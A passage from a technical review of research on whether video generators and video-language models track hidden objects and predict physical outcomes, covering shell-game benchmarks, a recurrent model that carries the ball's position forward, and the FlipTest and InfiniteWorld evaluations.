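V-JEPA 2's training hides the same blocks in every frame and about 90% of the picture overall, whereas the probe deletes one strip halfway through and leaves the rest visible. Xie and Alanwar therefore tried conditions closer to training. They hid a block throughout the clip and let the ball roll towards it for two seconds. One step after the ball entered the block, the three networks' estimates contained the ball in 8% (L), 52% (H) and 33% (g) of scenes, and in at most 30% after that. When they also hid 90% of the remaining picture, V-JEPA 2-H kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, with scores of 87 to 95%. The other two networks still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

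This pattern fits a network that fills a gap from its surroundings at the same instant and uses the past only when those surroundings are missing. The result of another test also fits. Xie and Alanwar made the ball visible again in the last four frames, so a viewer could infer it had been there all along. Only the prediction for the step just before it reappeared changed, from 0 to 15%.

The encoder keeps information about objects hidden in rendered boxes, but loses it when a real hand closes over an object. The experimenters added a coin to filmed hands, and a probe on the hand's features detected it with 75 to 89% accuracy while the palm was open. Accuracy fell to 56 to 59%, close to chance, once the hand closed.

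### What extra training changed

The released predictor almost never predicted a ball inside a closed box. Xie and Alanwar trained it for 3,000 more steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens, and left the encoder unchanged. It then predicted the ball in every test scene, even after the box had been closed for almost three seconds, and predicted no ball in boxes that had never held one. The training and test scenes came from the same rendering program, so the perfect score is unsurprising. With natural video as the background, the score was 85 to 97%.

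The same training raised V-JEPA 2-H's score on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. Xie and Alanwar also trained the predictor on other versions of the scenes, which complicates treating this gain as evidence that IntPhys measures object permanence.

| Extra training for V-JEPA 2-H's predictor | IntPhys score (%) | Scenes in which it expects the ball in a closed box (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 0–17 |
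| Balls in boxes, with the contents as the hidden part | 93.3 | 100 |
| The same kind of scenes, but the hidden part is never chosen to be the contents of a box | 94.3 | 0–30 |
| Scenes in which nothing moves | 93.8 | 0–30 |
| Scenes in which every object jumps to a random place in each frame | 88.7 | 0–30 |

The score rose by about as much when the training taught nothing about the contents of boxes. It rose by 4.5 points even when no object stayed in place from one frame to the next, so part of the gain came from practice with rendered scenes. The ranking of the last three versions also depended on how Xie and Alanwar averaged the surprise. The scores come from the original IntPhys clips, and the noise that Villar-Corrales and colleagues found in those clips may have affected the results.

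Further training on natural video taught V-JEPA 2-L either to continue a hidden object's motion or to leave the object where it was, depending on the masks used, but not to keep a general record of hidden objects. After 16,000 further steps with V-JEPA's usual masks, the network kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but it still lost a stationary one in most scenes. When training also included masks that hide a region only from some moment onwards, the network kept track of a stationary ball to the end of the clip, but in 82% of scenes it placed a moving ball where the ball had last been visible.

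### Hidden objects in generated video

Cosmos-Predict1-4B, a video generator from NVIDIA, predicts compressed video one piece at a time from the pieces before it. Xie and Alanwar gave it clips in which a ball enters a box, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the box opening with a ball inside and opening empty. They then subtracted the same measure for clips in which the ball left the frame instead, so that a positive result was evidence of memory. When the box stayed in place, the result was positive in 97% of scenes after one second and 87% after two. When the box moved, it was positive in 53% after one second and 23% after two. The model's predictions reflected the ball's continued existence but not its movement with the box.

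Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, tried to teach a video generator to keep track of hidden objects. They wrote 150 programs that render short scenes about hidden or solid objects, such as balls rolling through a tunnel or a cup moving on a turntable, and used each program to produce 10,000 clips. Every clip lasts about five seconds, and its key event happens in the second half. They trained Cosmos3-Nano, a 16-billion-parameter model, to generate the second half from the first. They call the data WROP and the trained model PWM-WROP.

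Twenty people then compared pairs of continuations from 14 systems without knowing which system had made them. Zhang and colleagues used the 361 comparisons to calculate ratings like those used in chess. PWM-WROP came third with 1,680 points, behind Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, which tied at 1,724, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Among the four systems that continue a clip directly from its last frame, PWM-WROP had the highest rating. The next highest had 1,457, so PWM-WROP would be expected to win about 78% of direct comparisons between the two.

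In the turntable scene, a ball is under the front cup of three identical ones. The table makes a half turn, and a cup then has to lift to reveal the ball. PWM-WROP lifted the cup now at the back. Seedance 2.5, which drew the rotation correctly, revealed the ball at the front, as if it had stayed in place while its cup moved away. Across all scenes, PWM-WROP ranked first at restoring a still scene after a screen passed in front of it, third on scenes with containers and eighth on scenes with collisions.

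The experiment shows that a generator can learn to produce correct outcomes for hidden objects in familiar kinds of scene. It does not show how much the training helped, because the original Cosmos3-Nano was not among the 14 systems. The test clips were new, but their scenes came from the same 150 programs as the training scenes. Raters also judged natural motion and fit to the prompt along with permanence.

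### Video-language models and the shell game

One way to test this is to ask a video-language model which cup a ball is hidden under. The Perception Test, a 2023 collection of filmed clips, includes 189 real cup games in its test set, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on them. Liu and Lee audited these clips in March 2026. In some, the cups were transparent or looked different from one another. In others, the film continued until someone lifted the cups. On the 107 clips without such cues, Gemini 3 Pro scored 36%. On the 65 clips with three cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing.

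Liu and Lee's benchmark, VET-Bench, has 50 of their cup games and 50 card games, each with five swaps. In the card games, the player follows a queen that has been turned face down. Models scored close to one third even when they wrote out their reasoning.

Varying the number of swaps shows that the models failed to track the cups as they moved. With no swaps, most models were nearly perfect, so they expected the ball to remain under its cup. Accuracy fell sharply with one swap, and after a few more the models were guessing. They did no better than chance even with two cups, where it's enough to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Some models described the shuffle only in general terms ("the cups move around"). Gemini 3 Pro wrote out a full list of swaps and drew the right conclusion from it, but the list often contained swaps that had not happened.

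Cohen and Mooney's benchmark, MET-Bench, removes the difficulty of perceiving motion by showing each swap as a still image that marks which two shells change places. Six models named the swap in a single image correctly every time. Yet after ten images, with instructions to reason step by step, GPT-4o found the ball in 36.6% of games. When told to first translate each image into a written swap and then reason from the list, it found the ball in 98.2%. GPT-4o could identify the swaps and apply the rule to a written list, but it did not reliably apply the rule to a sequence of images.

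Training with rewards for correct answers did not close this gap. Cohen and Mooney trained the small model Gemma 3 4B on written swaps. Its score on written games rose from 37.6% to 92.2%, but it stayed at chance on pictures. Training on pictures raised its picture score to 90.4% but left it near chance on text. If the network had learned a single record of the ball's position that both words and pictures could update, training on one should have improved its score on the other.

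### Why following identical objects is hard to compute

The order of the swaps matters. A ball that starts on the left ends up on the right if the dealer swaps left–middle and then middle–right, but in the middle if the dealer reverses the order. A viewer can combine the swaps one at a time, which takes as many steps as there are swaps. Combining neighbouring swaps in parallel is faster. Sixteen swaps become eight combined rearrangements, then four, two and one, so sixteen swaps take four rounds, and doubling the number of swaps adds only one more round.

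Liu and Lee proved that tracking five or more identical objects is NC1-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in NC1, the class of problems that a circuit of reasonable size can solve in a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with the size of the input.

Liu and Lee first show that the problem is in NC1. Because they limit how far objects can move between frames, two successive frames determine exactly one rearrangement, and a circuit can combine all the rearrangements in rounds. To show that the problem is as hard as any in NC1, they start from a problem already known to be NC1-complete, which is to decide whether a list of swaps between neighbours in a row of five items returns every item to its starting place. They turn any such list into a video in which one object passes above its neighbour at each swap. A system that could track five objects in every video could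 therefore solve the list problem.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers however long its input is. Earlier theoretical work showed that a single pass through such a network can solve only problems in TC0, the class solvable by fixed-depth circuits whose gates can count their inputs. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can track five identical objects through arbitrarily long videos and answer in a single pass. It needs more passes, which it can get, for example, by writing down intermediate results, because each new word takes another pass.

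The proof concerns five or more objects and sequences of unlimited length, so it does not explain why models failed with three cups and five swaps. Smaller numbers may allow shortcuts. A network with dozens of layers could in principle handle a short game in one pass, but training it to do so can be difficult. Liu and Lee trained a three-billion-parameter model on 500 cup games, giving it only the final answers, and after 60 rounds through the data it still did no better than chance.

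### Reasoning in text

By autumn 2026 the March results no longer described the best models. In *Ask About the Right Moment*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, allowed to reason in text, scored 94% on VET-Bench's cup games and GPT-6.1 scored 100%. On the 107 filtered clips of real cup games, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 36%, GPT-5.5 scored 68.2% and GPT-6.1 scored 92.5%. GPT-6.1 still scored 91.3% when the researchers mirrored the clips, so it was not repeating memorised answers. Open models from eight families remained close to chance on VET-Bench.

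In November, Ye, Xu and colleagues tested newer models with and without written reasoning (*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, 2026). The table shows accuracy in per cent. The 10-swap and 50-swap games use still images from MET-Bench, and the others use videos. The last two rows show models that Ye and colleagues trained on the games.

| System | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Shells, 10 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Shells, 50 swaps |
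|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5, direct answer | 32 | 38 | 36.4 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30 | 26 | 34 | 32 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 96 | 100 | 97.6 | 34 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning | 84 | 92 | 99 | 78 | 97 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned, direct answer | 100 | 100 | 91.6 | 37 | 38 |
| RecurrentVLM, direct answer | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 91 | 99 |

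Models that answered directly were still guessing. With reasoning, both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did well on short games, but only GPT-6 Sol kept most of its accuracy on long ones. A steady rate of mistakes cannot account for Claude's drop. Suppose a model keeps hold of the ball at each swap with probability λ and guesses once it has lost it. Its accuracy after n swaps is then

λⁿ + (1 − λⁿ)/3.

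Claude scored 97.6% after ten swaps, which implies λ¹⁰ ≈ 0.96 and a score of about 89% after fifty, but it scored 40%. The same calculation for GPT-6 Sol gives 95%, close to its actual 97%. Something other than a constant risk of error must affect Claude on longer games, perhaps how it handles many images or how much it reasons.

Open models can reach high scores on short games when a separate program tracks the objects. Yang and colleagues built a system in which SAM 2.1 numbers every cup and follows it. The video-language model only has to give the number of the cup that the ball was under just after it disappeared, and the system then reads that cup's final position from the tracks. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the system solved all of VET-Bench.

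When Yang and colleagues instead asked Qwen3-VL-8B where the ball was at the end, with the same numbered tracks drawn on the video, it scored 28% on the cup games. It could identify which cup had covered the ball but could not update the ball's location as the cups moved. The system's advantage was smaller on real cup games (51.4% against 33.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B alone), mostly because the model identified the wrong cup or the tracker lost one. GPT-6.1 scored lower with the tracker (71.0%) than without it.

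### A network that carries the position forward

RecurrentVLM, which Ye and colleagues built from the open model Qwen3.5-4B, tracks the ball without writing anything down. It processes video in groups of two frames, each covering a quarter of a second. In an ordinary attention layer, the output z for the current group depends on the layer's inputs x for all groups so far:

zₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ).

These inputs come from the layer below. If the network works out the ball's position after one swap in layer 3, it can combine that result with the next swap only in a higher layer, so a long game uses up the layers. RecurrentVLM lets each attention layer read its own earlier outputs instead:

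zₜ = f(xₜ, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁).

A layer can now take the position it worked out for the previous group, apply the current swap and store the result for the next group. The number of updates therefore grows with the length of the video without adding layers.

Ye and colleagues trained this network and an ordinary version of Qwen3.5-4B on the same data. Both had to produce the right final answer a to the question q, and also name the ball's position sₜ after every group of frames G:

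L = − log p(a | G₁ … G_T, q) − Σₜ log p(sₜ | G₁ … Gₜ).

The ordinary version solved the short games but was near chance on 30 swaps, although its training had included games of that length. RecurrentVLM, trained on at most 30 swaps, scored 99% on 50 swaps and 84% on 100. In a separate experiment with five cups and up to three balls, it scored at least 87% on 50 swaps, while the ordinary version scored at most 44%. Extra depth was no substitute for recurrence, since running the ordinary network twice over the input gave 57.4% on the ten-swap games. RecurrentVLM also needed the extra training signal, and it stayed at chance when Ye and colleagues removed the questions about intermediate positions.

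They then trained linear probes to read the ball's position from each layer after every swap. In the ordinary network, the position first became readable about one attention layer later for every two swaps, and after about ten swaps it was not readable from any layer. In RecurrentVLM, it was readable after the fourth of eight attention layers throughout games of 100 swaps, with about 95% accuracy on average. The position was readable before any question arrived, so the network was not reconstructing the shuffle in response to a question.

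The input to that fourth layer contained the current swap but not the ball's position. After the layer's attention step, probes could read the ball's previous position, and after its final step they could read the new one 99% of the time. The layer therefore computes the function sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) from the definition of a world model, where sₜ is the ball's position and aₜ is the swap.

To check that the network uses this record, Ye and colleagues replaced its stored outputs partway through one game with those from another game. In 98% of cases, the later answers switched to the ball's position in the other game. Replacing only the stored outputs for the latest group of frames switched the answers in 83% of cases. Turning off any one of six attention heads in the fourth layer lowered accuracy on 50-swap games to between 28 and 57%.

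The network learned to track the hidden ball suddenly. It made little progress on shell games for about 1,200 steps, and then its loss fell almost to zero within 300 steps. By step 1,240 it had learned the rule for updating the ball's position, since its answer after each swap nearly always matched its own previous answer updated by that swap, but it still lost the ball in longer games.

RecurrentVLM scored 76.7% on 2,000 questions about ordinary clips from the Perception Test, compared with 78.5% for the same model without recurrence. The recurrent version was better at questions about the state of things after an action but 7.7 points worse at questions about the order of events. Storing the latest state seems to overwrite details of earlier moments.

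RecurrentVLM is the clearest case here of a video-language model whose answers are determined by an internal record of a hidden object. But Ye and colleagues changed the network's structure and trained it to report the ball's position at every step. Their result shows that a model can keep such a record, but it doesn't show that ordinary training on captions and questions produces one.

### Does a written record count as the model's own?

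GPT-6 Sol finds the ball after 50 swaps by writing out its reasoning. Whether this counts as keeping track depends on which part of the system does the tracking. In Yang and colleagues' system, an outside program follows the cups, so the model does not track them itself. When a model writes its own notes, the text carries the state from one step to the next, but the same network processes the video, works out each new position and reads the notes back.

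Molmo2, an open model, shows this division of labour. It writes the target's coordinates every half second and then names the final position. After Liu and Lee used 300 text-only examples to train it to base its answer on these coordinates, its score on VET-Bench rose from near chance to 91%. The text contains only the cup's past positions, so the network still has to find the right cup among identical ones to write each new pair of coordinates. Its typical mistake was a sudden jump to a different cup, which is an error in tracking rather than in recording positions. The skill was also narrow, as the same model scored 32.7% on real cup games in Yang and colleagues' tests.

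The theory of fixed-depth networks gives a reason to count such notes as legitimate. If a network can't combine a long series of swaps in one pass, it needs somewhere to store intermediate results, such as text. Liu and Lee suggest that eye movements may do a similar job for people, who update their view of the scene as they follow the cup.

However, notes are not the same as an internal record, because a model may reconstruct the shuffle only when it starts writing. Notes can also be incomplete. They are enough when the state is one of three positions, but in a kitchen a later question may concern a hidden object that the notes never mentioned. A model may also list the positions and answer correctly without using the list. An experimenter could test this by changing one position in the notes and seeing whether the answer changes, as Venturoli and colleagues did with StateCraft's written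 record.

Success with written reasoning is therefore good evidence that a model can track a hidden object, but weak evidence that it does so while processing a video. On the 50-swap games, GPT-6 Sol scored 97% with reasoning and 35% without it. When it had to answer immediately, its activations did not supply the ball's final position, whatever else they held.

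## Do predictions depend on the physical state of the scene?

To follow the ball in a shell game, a system needs to record one fact, which cup the ball is under. To predict what happens next, it also has to use such facts, so that its prediction changes when they do. A system that uses the overhang of the 20-centimetre box at the edge of the table will predict that the box stays when 9 centimetres stick out and falls when 11 do.

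*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on this idea, run on 11 video generators in November 2026. FlipTest has 1,680 starting frames from 25 tasks, including boxes on edges, balls above pipes, seesaws and rows of dominoes.

### Pairs, control steps and sweeps

Each task has a margin m(s), which measures how far the state s is from the tipping point. Its sign decides the outcome y:

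y(s) = 1 if m(s) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

For the box, the margin m is the distance of the box's centre past the table edge. The box stays when 7.1 centimetres of it stick out (m = −2.9 centimetres) and falls when 12.9 centimetres stick out (m = +2.9 centimetres). For a ball resting on a pipe, m is the radius of the opening minus the radius of the ball.

The two frames of each minimal pair lie on opposite sides of the tipping point. FlipTest has 150 simulated pairs and 150 realistic ones. In a simulated pair, the margins are −δ and +δ, and the rest of the scene stays the same. For the box, δ ranges from 0.8 to 4.5 centimetres, so some pairs are subtle and others are obvious. Of the 300 realistic frames, 59 come from filmed events. The rest are edited photographs or artificial stills, and the edit determines the right answer.

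The generator receives one frame and a prompt that lists the possible outcomes. For the simulated box, the prompt also mentions that the result depends on the overhang. The generator solves a pair only if both videos show the right outcome. Guessing solves 25% of pairs, as in other pair tests.

A generator could also pass some pairs by changing its prediction whenever the picture changes. To detect this, Luo and colleagues made 150 groups of four simulated frames, with margins of −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ. If δ is 1 centimetre, the box sticks out by 7, 9, 11 and 13 centimetres. Each step moves it by 2 centimetres, but only the step from 9 to 11 changes the outcome. Selective sensitivity is the difference between two flip rates:

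selective sensitivity = (flip rate at the crossing step) − (average flip rate at the other two steps).

The table works this out for four imaginary systems.

| System | 7 cm | 9 cm | 11 cm | 13 cm | Flips at the crossing | Flips elsewhere | Selective sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true tipping point | stay | stay | fall | fall | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Always predicts a fall | fall | fall | fall | fall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
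| Tosses a coin each time | either | either | either | either | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Puts the tipping point at 12 cm | stay | stay | stay | fall | 0 | ½ | −½ |

The system that places the tipping point at 12 centimetres does use the overhang, yet it scores below chance. Luo and colleagues therefore added sweeps, which take 30 closely spaced states of one scene and record how often the event happens at each. A system with a misplaced tipping point would show a jump in the wrong place, while one that ignores the margin would produce a flat line.

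### How the video generators did

The best generator, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of pairs, and the other ten solved between 5.7% and 14.3%. The next table compares Gemini Omni's results on 150 pairs of each kind with those expected from guessing.

| | Both right | Same outcome twice | Outcomes swapped | Unclear, or judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 37.5 | 75 | 37.5 | 0 |
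| Gemini Omni, realistic pairs | 47 | 86 | 4 | 13 |
| Gemini Omni, simulated pairs | 8 | 100 | 4 | 38 |

The model fell below chance mainly because it often generated the same outcome for both frames, which guarantees one mistake per pair. Among pairs with clear outcomes, the 11 generators did this on 72% of realistic pairs and 89% of simulated ones, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The low score is therefore a sign of insensitivity to the difference between the frames, not of individual predictions that are wrong more than half the time.

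On realistic pairs, Gemini Omni's predictions did depend on something in the frame. Its two videos showed different outcomes in 51 pairs, and it matched them to the correct scenes in 47 of those. Luo and colleagues attribute the higher scores on realistic scenes to familiar cues, and some of these pairs do differ in ways that are easy to see. In one task, a hand holds a cup that either fits inside another cup or is too large. The generators solved 52.7% of those pairs on average, but only 4.5% of the pairs with an object at the edge of a desk.

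None of the generators solved any of the 15 simulated box pairs. In the pair where the box's centre was 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in one scene and 2.9 centimetres past it in the other, six generators made the box fall in both scenes.

The control steps and sweeps gave the same result. Selective sensitivity ranged from −0.07 to +0.07, and none of the 11 values was distinguishable from zero. In the sweeps, which Luo and colleagues ran on three of the video generators, the event's frequency differed by at most 0.06 between the two sides of the tipping point. This rules out the explanation that the generators use the margin but put the tipping point slightly off. Model size made little difference. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super solved 13.7% of pairs and the smaller Cosmos3-Nano solved 10.7%.

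Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *GeoFlip Preview* in October, using a separate set of simulated pairs and 16 generators, six of which are also in FlipTest. In one pair, increasing an overhang from 0.39 to 0.79 metres makes the object fall, but the open generator Wan2.2 made it fall in both cases. Wan2.2 nevertheless had the highest score, 28.0%, for showing the right event.

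That score averages accuracy over the possible outcomes of each task, so a model that always showed the same outcome would score 50% on a task with two. The best score of 28% suggests that many videos showed no recognisable version of either outcome. Li and colleagues also checked whether objects bent, vanished or multiplied. DynamiCrafter kept the scene intact in 59.0% of cases but showed the right event in only 16.9%, so an intact scene is poor evidence of a correct prediction.

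### Perceiving, predicting and rendering

A generator has to perceive the scene's physical state, predict what follows from it and render the result as video. Luo and colleagues took these three stages from an earlier system, Visual De-animation (2017), and compared the generators with systems that skip a stage or carry it out separately.

A video-language model that answers in text does not have to render anything. Given the same starting frames, Gemini 3.6 Flash changed its answer on 61% of crossing steps and 15% of the others, a selective sensitivity of +0.46. The frames therefore contain the information that determines the outcome, and a network can extract enough of it to respond to the tipping point.

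The newer Gemini 4 Argon, also answering directly, solved 87.3% of the realistic pairs and was right on 74.2% of the sweep frames. Its accuracy fell to 38% next to the tipping point, which is worse than chance because its errors within a task tended to be in the same direction. For example, it judged 42 blocks at rest on a slope to be sliding.

Most of these errors disappeared when the same model could measure the image. Luo and colleagues let it write and run Python code to locate edges and compare lengths, but barred it from using a physics engine. It solved 93.3% of the realistic pairs and missed only 3 of the 480 sweep frames, all of them seesaws very close to balance. A typical run took about ten minutes. In another version, the model measured the image, recorded its prediction and then rebuilt the scene in a physics engine. Running the simulation changed the prediction in only 4 of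 761 scenes. Prediction is easy in these tasks once the measurement is done, because it mostly means comparing a length or an angle with a threshold.

To test rendering separately, Luo and colleagues replaced the prompt sentence that offered both possibilities with one that stated the correct outcome, such as "The box tips over the edge and falls to the floor." Gemini Omni's pair accuracy rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, with 86.7% on realistic pairs and 60.7% on simulated ones. The model can usually render the correct outcome when the prompt states it.

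Luo and colleagues conclude that generators fail mainly at reading the physical state and secondarily at rendering. The experiment supports the second claim, but the first goes beyond the evidence. When the prompt states the outcome, the generator doesn't have to perceive the state or predict what follows, so the rise from 18.3% to 73.7% cannot show which ability was missing. The measuring agent shows what a different network can get from the frame. The generator might register the overhang well but fail to connect it with falling, or it might favour the outcome most common in similar footage. One could separate these explanations by stating the measured overhang in the prompt but not the outcome, or by probing the generator's activations for the overhang.

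The video-language model's success also shows only that it can read a state from one still picture. Following a state through a video is harder, as the shell game shows.

### What the model judges leave open

FlipTest involves thousands of generated videos, so Luo and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash to label the outcome of each one. Each model received only the video and a list of possible outcomes, with instructions to label what happened whether or not it was physically sensible. Their labels matched on 85.8% of 6,600 videos, but both models come from the same developer, so they may share some mistakes. The researchers also labelled 600 videos themselves, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's labels matched theirs on 79%.

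Judging errors do not explain the low pair accuracy. Disagreements between the two judges counted as failures, but dropping the second judge would raise Gemini Omni's score on realistic pairs only from 31.3% to 34.7%. The test with the outcome in the prompt used only one judge, which slightly inflates its 73.7% score, but by far too little to explain the rise.

The errors matter more for selective sensitivity. Luo and colleagues point out that mistakes unrelated to the tipping point affect the flips at the crossing and elsewhere equally. That is true, but such mistakes also shrink the difference between them. Suppose a judge reports the wrong one of two outcomes with probability e, independently for each video. Exactly one of two labels is then wrong with probability 2e(1 − e), which hides a real flip or creates a false one. The measured value becomes

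measured selective sensitivity = (1 − 2e)² × true selective sensitivity.

If all of the 21% disagreement with human labels were mistakes of this kind, the factor would be 0.58², or about 0.34. A generator with a true selective sensitivity of 0.2 would then score 0.07, the highest score any generator got, so FlipTest does not rule out a weak dependence on the state. But a generator that always switched at the right point would still score about 0.34, and none came near that. The real shrinkage is probably milder, because some of the disagreements involve the label "unclear". The video-language model answered in text and needed no judge, so its +0.46 did not shrink.

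Li and colleagues used judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the judges ranked the generators in nearly the same order. The rank correlation was 0.906 for showing the right event and 0.929 for keeping the scene intact. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one company's judge, but both judges could still mislabel many individual videos.

### Worlds with different physics

A video-language model can do well on FlipTest by estimating a length and applying a rule it learned from text, such as "a box tips when its centre passes the edge". Testing whether the model also takes account of how things move in the clip requires breaking the familiar rules. *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, October 2026) does this with 3,382 simulated clips. Some follow normal physics, and others change one or two of six factors: the direction of gravity, its strength, friction, bounciness, air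 resistance and a sideways pull on moving objects.

In one clip, gravity pulls upwards, and the model has to choose which aspect of physics differs from normal: the direction of gravity, its strength, surface friction or none. In another, each bounce is higher than the last, and the model has to estimate the height of each bounce relative to the one before. The right answer is 1.69.

Zhang and colleagues asked each model every question with no frames, with twelve frames in order, and with the same twelve frames shuffled, keeping the wording and options the same. The table shows the scores over all 15,229 questions. The last two columns show how often each model answered that the physics was normal when it saw the frames in order and was asked which factor had changed. The figures for normal clips are calculated from the published totals.

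| Model | Text only (%) | Frames in order (%) | Frames shuffled (%) | Answers "normal" on normal clips (%) | Answers "normal" on altered clips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.7 | 55.9 | 43.8 | 37 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.1 | 44.8 | 35.4 | 14 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.2 | 38.1 | 36.5 | 32 | 21 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.7 | 45.8 | 42.8 | 63 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.5 | 43.2 | 41.4 | 91 | 64 |
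| Gemma4-12B | 31.0 | 38.2 | 38.3 | 36 | 33 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19 points higher with ordered frames than on text alone, and shuffling the frames lowered its score by 12 points, so it made some use of motion. Shuffling lowered the scores of the open models in the table by at most 3 points. Zhang and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a smaller selection of questions that gives each question type equal weight. It scored 39.0% on text alone, 54.9% with ordered frames and 47.5% with shuffled frames. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the same selection were close to these, at 42.1%, 59.0% and 48.1%.

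Zhang and colleagues emphasise how often models fall back on familiar physics. Without frames, Qwen3.8-27B answered "normal" to 95% of the questions about altered clips, which is sensible when it can't see the clip. With the frames, it still did so for 64% of them, even when the experimenters moved that answer to another position in the list.

That finding does not hold for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the familiar answer, "normal", on only 10% of altered clips, but it also gave that answer on just 37% of normal clips. Both it and Qwen3.8-27B answered "normal" about 27 percentage points more often on normal clips than on altered ones, so they seem about equally able to tell the two apart, though they differ in which answer they lean towards. GPT-5.6 Sol was better at naming what changed, which it did correctly on 59% of altered clips, compared with 21% for Qwen3.8-27B.

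Another kind of question shows two clips from one altered world and asks whether a third clip comes from the same world. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75.6% right, compared with 49.7% without frames. It was right on 86% of clips from the same world, but on only 32% of clips where the same factor had changed by a different amount. It could often tell that a world had extra air resistance, for example, but not how much. FlipTest's tipping points also depend on amounts, and Gemini needed measuring tools to be accurate near the boundary.

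Some of InfiniteWorld's questions are weak evidence because their wording reveals too much about the answers. After looking at the answers, Zhang and colleagues wrote simple rules that use only the text. On questions that compare an object's position at two times, always choosing "about the same height" scored 47.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.5% with the frames. On numerical estimates, a few fixed guesses scored 58.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.6%. Most of the moments named in the position questions also fall between the twelve frames, which have no time labels. The questions about which factor changed and which world a clip comes from are better evidence.

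### Seeing the scene and predicting what follows

A video-language model that makes a wrong prediction may have misread the scene, or read it correctly and worked out the wrong consequence. The WM-ABench benchmark, which Gao and colleagues released in June 2025, tests perception and prediction separately. It covers 23 abilities, including recognising colour and direction of motion, and predicting the effect of a push. The best of the original 11 models averaged 67.7% on the perception tasks and 47.5% on the prediction tasks.

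Gao and colleagues then selected the scenes in which all the models they compared answered every relevant perception question correctly. If misperception were the main cause of the bad predictions, accuracy should have risen sharply on these scenes. It rose by 1 to 4 points for sliding and falling objects and hardly changed for collisions. This suggests that the models did not know what would follow from the scene's physical state. However, a multiple-choice question about position is a coarse check, because a model may know that the box is near the edge without knowing whether it sticks out by 9 or 11 centimetres.

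Some of the perceptual errors were systematic. The models tended to judge that blue objects moved faster than green ones, which would not happen if the network represented speed separately from colour. To measure such mixing, Gao and colleagues changed one property, such as colour, and recorded how much accuracy on an unrelated question varied:

entanglement = (1/N) Σ |p̄ − pᵢ| / p̄,

where pᵢ is the accuracy with the i-th of N colours and p̄ is the average. If a model counts red objects correctly 80% of the time, blue ones 70% and green ones 60%, the average is 70% and the entanglement is about 10%. For the effect of colour on counting, the real figures ran from 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 17% for Qwen2.5-VL. A model that ties speed to colour could still do well on ordinary videos, where the two rarely conflict.

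Motion was also difficult. In WM-ABench, nearly all models were close to chance at telling one path of motion from another. *VLM4D* (Zhou, Vilesov and colleagues, August 2025) tested direction of movement with about 1,800 questions on 1,000 short clips. In one clip, a car turns to its own left while the camera swings round with it, keeping it in the middle of the frame. A viewer has to use the background to see that the car is heading right, and GPT-4o answered left. Over the whole test, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62.0%, compared with 98.8% for people and about 24% for random choice.

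Training data offer a partial explanation. Captions in one large video collection often mention movement, but when Zhou and colleagues checked 100 that did, fewer than 10 described the motion accurately. Training on such captions does little to teach a model which way things move. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 80% of the filmed clips in the test raised its score on the rest from 43.4% to 55.6%, although some of that gain may come from learning patterns specific to the test.

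Recent models perceive scenes much better than those of 2025, but their predictions have improved less. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to September 2026 on real and generated clips. In one task, the model is given the start of a clip and chooses what happens next from options that may differ in small details, such as whether something stops just before a point or exactly at it.

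| Model | Recognising camera motion (%) | Recognising where things are and how they interact (%) | Explaining an event (%) | Predicting what happens next (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38.5 | 85.0 | 56.8 | 48.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 74.0 | 81.0 | 77.6 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5 | 79.0 | 68.8 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 58.5 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol, recognition of camera motion almost doubled and explanation improved by 21 points, but prediction did not improve. Explaining an event shown on the screen is easier than predicting one, because the outcome limits the possible causes.

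Ferrara's *DominoBench* gives models a series of hints about each still picture of a chain reaction to show which part of their prediction goes wrong. In one picture, a ball drops into a bucket on a seesaw and tips it if the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide, but not if it is 1.5. Claude Opus 5.5 got both versions wrong. Across 124 pictures, telling it which step decides the outcome raised its accuracy in predicting what happens to the person affected by that step from 59% to only 65%. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates helped the three Claude 5.5 models by at most 6 points, so misreading the picture was not their main problem. When the hint spelled out the deciding calculation and the quantities it needed, Opus 5.5 reached 91%.

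The hint supplies a formula and also quantities that a still picture cannot show, such as a ball's speed when it reaches a ledge. Without the hint, a model has to work out these quantities from the earlier steps.

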